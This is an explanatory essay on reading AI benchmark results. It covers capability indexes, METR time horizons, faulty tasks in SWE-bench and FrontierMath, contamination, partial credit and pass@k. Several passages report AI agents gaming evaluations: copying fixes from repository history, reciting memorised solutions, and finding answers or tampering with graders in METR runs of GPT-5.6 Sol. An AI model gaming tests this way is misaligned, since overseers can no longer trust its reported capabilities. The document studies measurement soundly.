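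Claudiness was only a little larger than random data would produce. The analysis also had to fill in missing scores using models with similar results, which may have made the data look tidier than they are. But Ho and colleagues found a similar split in the errors of their own formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

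### Why the scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

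If a high index value reflects general capability, it is a good sign even for tasks that no developer has thought about. If it instead reflects training for many particular kinds of task, it is a good sign only for tasks that resemble those. A company that wants to use a model for a new kind of work needs to know which is the case, but it cannot find out from correlations between popular benchmarks, because developers target those benchmarks.

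Comparing models from different years also raises the correlations. If developers improve coding, mathematics and vision by separate efforts every year, a model from 2025 will beat a model from 2019 at all three, and scores from those years will correlate strongly even though the abilities are unrelated. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks with results from many years tend to show higher correlations for this reason. The same effect probably explains part of the good match between capability estimates and time horizons.

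A better test would be a benchmark for something unusual that no model had trained on. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI suggests this test but points out that outsiders cannot tell what counts as unusual because they do not know what the models saw in training.

Model size could also explain the general factor, because models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, tend to do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for openly available models. The data cover 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of questions on topics such as sarcasm, logic and tracking shuffled objects.

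Kearns compared two established approaches and a combination of them. Factor models infer hidden abilities from the correlations between tests and allow for separate error in each test. Scaling laws predict scores from an AI model's size, or from principal components that stand in for abilities. The combined approach infers hidden abilities and allows for error, as factor models do, but also lets the AI model's size influence those abilities.

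To test the predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to estimate how those abilities related to performance on it, then predicted the top 20%. The errors below are averages over the 19 tasks, on a transformed scale, so only the comparison between them matters.

| Method | Mean squared error on the top 20% |
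|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Scaling law with principal components | 1.473 |
| Combined model | 1.156 |

A model's results on 18 tasks predict its result on the nineteenth far better than its size does, which supports the idea that the tasks have something in common. It is less clear which of the two better methods predicts more accurately. The combined model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the difference came from a single task.

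Kearns also argues that the general factor is an illusion caused by size. In an ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. In the combined model, three factors replaced it, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. But the combined model both accounts for size and replaces straight lines with logistic curves. When Kearns used the curves and left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curves alone seem to have broken up the general factor. And when Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

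Finding several factors would not rule out a general one. In the leading theory of human abilities, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory correlate with each other, and a general factor, g, accounts for those correlations. Kearns's factors can also correlate, so models could have a general factor too.

All 19 tasks use multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, so the study cannot show whether a common factor extends to agents that repair software or use a browser. The sample may also contain many models that are nearly identical. An earlier study of the same leaderboard removed redundant models, which reduced its sample from 3,862 to 591, whereas Kearns dropped only models with missing results.

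### Time horizons

An index value of 150 has no everyday meaning. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the current calculation.

METR has about 230 tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It times people on them, or estimates the time where it has no successful human attempt. A model then tries each task, typically eight times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

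probability of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula is much like the one behind the ECI, except that difficulty is the logarithm of human working time instead of a value inferred from the scores. When t = h, the logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is 50%. A horizon of four hours means that METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a person four hours, though the model itself may need much less time, or more.

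The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h · (1/4)^(1/β). If h is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 and 15 minutes when β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ by a factor of four in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

For recent models, the estimate rests on very few long tasks. When METR updated its suite in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following month, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence of where it would start to fail. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate to 7 hours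 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well.

Short tasks can also distort the result. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell because failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops below 50% at a longer task length.

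Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that a chart built on it does not address reliability. This is a fair criticism of how people read the chart, and the 80% figure is more useful to anyone who needs reliable work. But the higher bar does not make the measurement more precise. Across the reasonable curve fits METR tried for Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and about 2 at 80%.

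Marcus adds that the tasks involve software development, not general intelligence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) accepts that the original suite covered only software and research, and extends the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Even within research, a horizon may not carry over to ordinary work, because real projects are messier than tasks that a program can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks inside those companies than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

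### Different tests, different numbers

Every combined measure depends on which tests go into it. For example, Ho and colleagues show that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately roughly doubles its weight, although no question or answer has changed.

Earlier factor studies of language models disagreed on the number of factors, with one finding three and another finding a single general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes the conflict to test collections that cover too few kinds of ability.

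The general factor also depends on the test-takers. If every model scores zero on a task, that task cannot correlate with anything, so the factor will not reflect it. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* runs into a related problem when it puts people on the same scale as models. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both, and the analysis tries four separate skills instead of one. The ECI can rank AI models against each other, but the capability it measures is general only among AI models.

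Because the tests matter so much, a new version of an index can change a model's number when the model has stayed the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new estimates for models that METR tested again after it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks:

| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
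| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89. In March 2026, about five weeks after that update, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

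Scores on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also depend on the version of the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. Someone who found the two numbers in different articles might conclude that Astra had become worse. A rival that scored 56 on version 4.3 would be ahead of Astra on that version, even though 56 is lower than Astra's score on version 4.1.1.

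The ECI changes less visibly, because Epoch AI recalculates all the values together as new results come in. A model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven newly tracked benchmarks would feed into the index. A publisher who quotes an index value should therefore give the version, or the date if there is no version number, and take all the values in a comparison from the same edition.

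## Checking that the tasks are valid, unseen and unchanged

Every capability index and time horizon starts from results on individual tasks, and so does a plain percentage. If a task has a wrong answer key, or if its solution is in a model's training data, every number that includes the task inherits the fault. Anyone who publishes or judges a score should ask four questions about the tasks, in this order:

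1. Can a competent person solve each task from what it states?
2. Does the grader accept right answers and reject wrong ones?
3. Could the model have seen the task or its solution before the test?
4. Is this the same set of tasks as in the result it is being compared with?

Even experts can misword a short problem. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a mistake in the statement of one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, but the grader had marked them wrong because it was checking for the answer to a different problem.

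### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The tests for each task in SWE-bench Verified come from the project's developers, who wrote them to check one particular fix. The model receives only the bug report and the code, so it can write a correct fix and still fail the tests because of a detail missing from the report.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the 500 were still faulty.

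Over the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

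| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check things that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report is a request for diagrams that take account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the report, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests run its code. Another task comes from a change to sympy, a mathematics library, that fixed three issues with one function. The task describes one issue, but the tests check all three.

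The 82 problems are 59.4% of those that OpenAI audited and 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share of the benchmark may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests probably don't reject many correct fixes, but they may accept wrong ones.

### Graders that accept too much

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, mixed with some human-written ones, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had adopted all of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests.

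The tests may have been wrong about fewer than half of the fixes, because some of the rejected fixes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A human developer would normally get the chance to revise those. The tests accepted a wrong answer only when a fix did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. Both kinds of rejection matter to a company that wants to merge code without editing it.

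When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark from Scale AI, SWE-bench Pro. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the model had to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests still supply an email address. In another, the project's developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave the same as "is one of". They later corrected this, but the benchmark had copied the original tests, which fail a correct solution.

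OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task in parallel. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

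The tasks had four kinds of fault: tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, tests that checked too little, and descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description specified one space but whose hidden test required two. The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the estimate of 30% may be too low.

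An audit of tasks doesn't show how often the grader makes mistakes in practice. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure this on 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and a language model judged whether each fix worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct fixes and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Datacurve reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3% for its own benchmark. The company has an interest in the result, and its judge can make mistakes too.

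If the rates are right, a system that truly solves 60 of 100 tasks would pass 60 × 0.76 + 40 × 0.085, or about 49. One that solves 20 would pass about 22. The grader's mistakes would shrink a real gap of 40 points to 27, and a system that solved every task would score 76%.

### Scores above the ceiling

The audit of SWE-bench Verified allows a similar calculation. Suppose the tests for the 82 faulty problems reject every correct solution that a model works out for itself. An honest system could then pass at most 418 of the 500 tasks:

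(500 − 0.594 × 138) / 500 = (500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, one tester's table of results, lists 88 scores, and 17 of them are above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 has the highest score, 97.0%, which means it passed 485 of the 500 tasks. It failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

A model might do this because its training data included the original fix. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model then implemented it.

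The model may also have found the fix during the test. A project's folder can contain its full history, including changes made after the bug report, and an agent can look them up. Epoch AI deletes the later history before it runs SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder.

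There are also innocent explanations, because the assumption behind the 83.6% is very strict. A test that requires one function name rejects most correct fixes, but a model that has learned a project's naming conventions may use the same name. OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some passes may be legitimate, and o3 may have solved some of these tasks in a few of its 64 runs.

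METR's study also suggests that tests reject correct fixes less often than the ceiling implies. Its maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found valid fixes for only one task. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because a model can write a wrong fix for a task that also has a bad test. But if the tests for 82 tasks had been rejecting many correct fixes, the maintainers would probably have found valid fixes for more than one task, even in such a small sample.

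A score above 83.6% is therefore a reason to read the attempts on the faulty tasks. If a fix contains a name that appears in neither the bug report nor the code, the model may have remembered it or found it somewhere. The ceiling also affects how people interpret progress. A commenter in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had assumed that SWE-bench Verified scores would level off well below 100%, and had not been sure that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could score 93.9%. The small gains before February 2026 could also have come from bad tests rather than from slower improvement in the models.

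### Testing for contamination

Contamination means that test tasks or their answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to this because its projects are public and developers train models on public code.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for details of the tasks. GPT-5 had each task's description, original fix and tests, and it had up to 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details of the task. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models reproduced details of some tasks that could only have come from training. Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced the exact change in a fix from only the task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

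The test shows that contamination exists but doesn't measure how much it raised any model's score. OpenAI gives no count of affected tasks, and a model that can recite a fix might have solved the task anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest in calling a benchmark contaminated if its rivals do well on it. But OpenAI implicated its own model too, and later withdrew its support for the replacement benchmark.

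*SWE-bench*, part of an online summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, describes how Anthropic tried to estimate the effect of memorisation on the model's scores. Claude compared each of the model's fixes with the original and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged for any model from all models' scores. *Section 6* of the same summary says that the results held up however strict Anthropic made the filter.

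This is better evidence than a bare score, but the filter is best at catching copied code. A model that has memorized only that the tests expect `get_annotation`, and writes the function itself, could easily pass the filter. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve the contamination.

### Private and semi-private tasks

Testers can prevent contamination by keeping the tasks secret, but to test a commercial model they usually have to send the tasks to its developer's servers. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* therefore distinguishes three sets of tasks. Anyone can download the public set. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, and requires every provider to sign an agreement not to retain the data. It calls this set "semi-private" because it accepts that some tasks may leak over time despite the agreements. Only a few trusted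 parties have access to the private set, which the foundation uses for its competition.

ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. A model that has trained on the public tasks should do better on them than on tasks it hasn't seen. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked as well.

The size of a normal gap depends on the benchmark. ARC Prize accepts a score from an outside submission only if the results on the public and semi-private tasks are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. Scores of 60% on the public tasks and 52% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 8 points, would be acceptable on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, but not on ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are about equally hard. The gap becomes less informative as scores approach 100%, because a model that solves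 nearly every task will have a small gap whether or not anything has leaked.

It also matters who has access to a private test set, because the company whose model is being tested may be among them. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to part of it. In the old version of Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. That is 25% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those it had. If OpenAI's access had helped the model, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had, but eight solved problems are too few to show whether access helped.

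Secrecy has a price, because outsiders cannot find mistakes in tasks they are not allowed to see. FrontierMath had a great many.

### FrontierMath before and after its correction

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

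| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI had to correct or remove 147 (42%) of the 350 problems. Two Tier 4 problems are public. The published scores normally cover only the private ones, whose number has fallen from 48 to 41.

Because Epoch AI removed seven of the 48 problems, a model's score can now rise without any change in its answers. A model that solved 24 of the original problems would have scored 50%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, the same 24 solutions would now give it 59%. A new model that scored 55% on the new version might therefore be worse than an old one that scored 50% on the old version.

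Some score differences are too large to come from the corrections alone. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 old problems in Epoch AI's usual setup. Even if all 12 corrections had turned a failure into a pass, it would have solved 18 of the 41 problems in the new version, or 44%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version.

Epoch AI has since run some older models on the new version. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, scores rose but the ranking stayed much the same. That is reassuring for anyone who used the old version to choose between models, but less so for anyone who used it to judge how far models were from solving research mathematics.

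### Frozen and renewed tasks

If a benchmark never changes, people can compare this year's models with last year's, but its mistakes remain and its answers gradually spread. New tasks solve both problems, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. New tasks also take a lot of work to write and check. Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks in DeepSWE from scratch, with hand-written graders that check what the code does rather than how it does it. Gabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

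Terminal-Bench 3.0 began with 74 tasks, and its builders plan to keep adding and repairing them. They do not rely on secrecy. The tasks are public, and agents have access to the internet, with an instruction not to look up solutions. Before they accept a task, the builders run a known solution to check that it passes and an agent that tries to cheat to check that it fails. They also ran the same systems on the new version and its predecessor:

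| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |

Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on the old version and by 12.7 on the new one. Grok 4.5 fell from second place to fourth. The new tasks are harder and cover more kinds of work, and either difference may explain the change in order. Contamination of the old tasks could also have contributed, but these figures alone are not enough to establish that.

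For most purposes, a benchmark that changes in numbered versions is better than one that never changes, as long as its builders keep each version fixed and rerun older systems when they release a new one. Each version number should refer to one exact list of tasks and the tests that grade them. OpenAI and Epoch AI both leave out some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI leaves out 16, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

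How much a tester has to rerun depends on what was wrong with the task. In January 2026, Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems. One had a bad grader, so Epoch AI regraded the models' saved answers. The other had a mistake in its statement, which meant the models had answered the wrong question, so Epoch AI reran that one problem for every model that had scored above 10%. Terminal-Bench also saves what each agent produces, so that its builders can regrade old attempts after they repair a test.

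After a larger change, testers have to rerun the whole benchmark. When Epoch AI overhauled its version of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it retested the most important models, and its main chart now leaves out earlier results. If a developer has withdrawn a model, nobody can retest it, so its score belongs in a separate series under the old version number.

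## Stating what counts as success and how often it was tried

Even with a sound, fixed list of tasks, a score depends on whether a nearly finished task earns any credit, whether a pass obtained by cheating counts as a success, and how many attempts the system had.

### Full completion and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks for agents that operate a computer. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow the company's guide, pick the right amount out of messy receipts, find the employee's details in an old report and deal with an email that arrives halfway through. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that does all this but skips a final check gets the same zero as an agent that does nothing. XLANG Lab therefore gave each task a list of checkpoints, 27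 on average, and the grader compares the final state of the computer with the whole list.

The checkpoints allow two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses the benchmark, defines them as follows, where N is the number of tasks and s_i is the share of the credit that the system earned on task i:

partial credit = 100 × Σ s_i / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s_i = 1) / N

These are XLANG Lab's results for three models at their highest reasoning effort, with several actions allowed per step. The last column is calculated from the other two.

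| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

GPT-5.5 fully completes far fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 but scores slightly higher on partial credit, because it gets further on the tasks it does not finish.

OpenAI has reported a partial-credit score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% counts only fully completed tasks, so the gap between the two doesn't show that agents have become more than three times as good. The closest comparison is with Opus 4.8's partial-credit score of 54.8%, and even that is valid only if both testers used the same tasks and the same version.

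Which score is more useful depends on whether a person will finish the work. A video editor may find a rough cut useful even if it needs another hour's work. An accounts department that receives a claim with the wrong amount has gained nothing, and may not notice the mistake. Full completion is the better headline score for work that nobody will check, but a tester who has the checkpoint results can publish both scores without running more tests.

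The rate of full completion can also change sharply when the underlying skill changes only slightly. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about 25% of the time (0.95^27). If it passes each checkpoint 99% of the time, it completes the task about 76% of the time, so a 4-point rise in partial credit triples the rate of full completion. Real checkpoints are not independent, since one early mistake can spoil several, but the example shows why a low completion rate is weak evidence that a system is far from being able to do the task.

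Partial credit can reward an agent for things the user did not want. In XLANG Lab's example, a task asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only that the route passes through the right places, a driving route also earns credit. The lab looked for such loopholes in every task, partly by having coding agents write tests to exploit them.

### Criteria, near misses and ratings

Artificial Analysis reported results in June 2026 for AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of 91 office tasks. The models have to search thousands of emails, chat messages and data files and produce the kind of document a client might ask for. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the tasks, no model scored above 50%.

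The average share of criteria passed can hide which criteria a model missed. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable documents, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. Such a detail may be only one of twenty criteria but still change the client's decision.

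The main AA-Briefcase ranking uses Elo ratings instead of either kind of percentage. In this system, which comes from chess, only the differences between ratings matter. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 1505 points and Claude Opus 5, at medium reasoning effort, 1470. Under the usual Elo formula, this 35-point lead means that GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 55% of direct comparisons. The lead does not show how many tasks either model completed, and both could have failed nearly all of them.

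For legal work, Artificial Analysis publishes a compromise between full and partial credit. On its benchmark Harvey LAB-AA, a panel of judges marks each task against a list of criteria. The all-pass rate counts only judgements in which every criterion was met, while the near-pass rates also allow one or two misses. A task with a material hallucination, meaning an important invented fact, scores zero under either rule. The near-pass rates are easy to interpret, because a lawyer can picture a document with one or two things to fix, but they treat all misses other than material hallucinations alike.

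### What goes into the denominator

Anyone who compares two OSWorld 2.0 scores also needs to know how many tasks each tester counted. *RSIAgent* uses the 82 tasks that run offline and counts one of them as zero because a setup failure left it without a valid score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) averages over all 108. The failed setup can lower a system's score by at most 1.2 points, but leaving out the other 26 tasks could change the score much more if they are harder or easier than the 82.

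Arithmetic can sometimes reveal an unstated denominator. On a benchmark of 108 tasks, completing 22 gives 20.4% and completing 23 gives 21.3%, so Opus 4.8's 20.6% cannot come from one complete run. It could be 22 out of 107, with one task dropped, or an average over several runs.

The judge is also part of the scoring rule. Programs do most of the grading on OSWorld 2.0, but a language model decides 11.5% of the total score by judging things like whether an email suits its context. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this, while *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same model as both judge and agent. A judge that shares the agent's weaknesses may miss some of the agent's mistakes.

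### ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

Most readers will take a score of 25% to mean that the system solved a quarter of the tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, it may have solved all of them. The benchmark consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and each game has several levels. A system that completes a level earns

score = min(1, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number that the system took. If the human baseline is 10 actions, the scores work out like this:

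| Actions the system took | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 1% |
| Never completed the level | 0% |

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. The cap at 1 means a system gains nothing by beating the human baseline, so it cannot make up for a failed level by outperforming humans on an easy one.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. If all levels counted equally, a system could get that score by completing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on about 8% of levels and failing the rest. Someone choosing a system for a job where extra actions don't matter would be impressed by the first result but have no use for the second. Publishers should therefore report the share of levels completed alongside the efficiency score.

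### Which humans?

The human score on ARC-AGI-3 is 100% if it means the share of environments that people can solve, and an estimated 48% if it means the average human tester's score on the public set. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) derives the second figure from official records of people's games.

Both figures can be true. "People can solve it" means only that somebody solved each game. The 48% is an average under the efficiency formula, which penalises ordinary testers for wasted actions and for levels they gave up on. A tester who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would score about 48%, because (1/1.44)² is about 0.48. The baseline must therefore represent better play than the average tester's.

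OpenAI had a reason to look for the 48% estimate, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public set in the company's preferred setup, which looks poor beside 100% but respectable beside 48%. That motive does not make the estimate wrong, and the comparison is fair as long as both scores come from the same games. Comparing the 48% with a model's score on the semi-private set would be unfair, because ARC Prize says the public games are harder.

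A human baseline needs as much description as a model's score. The publisher should say who the participants were, how many took part, whether they were paid for speed or accuracy, how many tries they had, and whether the figure is the average score, the best individual score or the group's combined score. The choice of score matters because a group can together solve 100% of the tasks even if each member solves only half.

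### Cheating and refusals

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the answers or tampering with the grader. In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The result was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts that cheated.

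The lowest figure results from treating cheating as failure and the highest from treating it as success, with the option of leaving those attempts out in between. An invented case shows why each choice is open to objection. In 100 attempts, a system succeeds honestly 50 times, fails 30 times and cheats 20 times:

| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50 of 100 | 50% |
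| Left out | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Success | 70 of 100 | 70% |

Counting cheating as failure, not success, is correct if the score is supposed to describe how much useful work the system does. But it may underestimate what the system could do, since it might have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the system would have succeeded on them as often as on the others. If it tends to cheat when it is stuck, the remaining 80 attempts are easier on average than the original 100, and the score is too high.

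The disagreement here covers 20 points for a percentage and a factor of more than 20 for Sol's time horizon. The time horizon varies so much because METR has few very long tasks, so a handful of changed results can move the fitted curve a long way. I would not quote any of the three figures alone. For the headline figure, it is most sensible to count detected cheating as failure and give the number of cheating attempts beside it, so that readers can work out the alternatives. Undetected cheating will still be counted as success, so the publisher should also say how it looked for cheating.

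Refusals raise a similar problem. When Claude Fable 5 declined a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers, so its score measures the two models together. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

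The combined score is the relevant one for a customer who will get the substitute answers. What Fable 5 can do by itself is harder to measure, because a model that refuses a biology question may know the answer. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a score of zero on those questions would reflect Anthropic's safeguards and provide almost no information about the model's knowledge.

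### One success, or success every time

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a description of success should include the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, while pass@k requires at least one success in k attempts and pass^k requires all k to succeed. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run tests on five suggestions and keep one that works, while pass^k is more useful to a company whose agent answers each customer once with nobody checking.

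Testers usually make n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. For a single task, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

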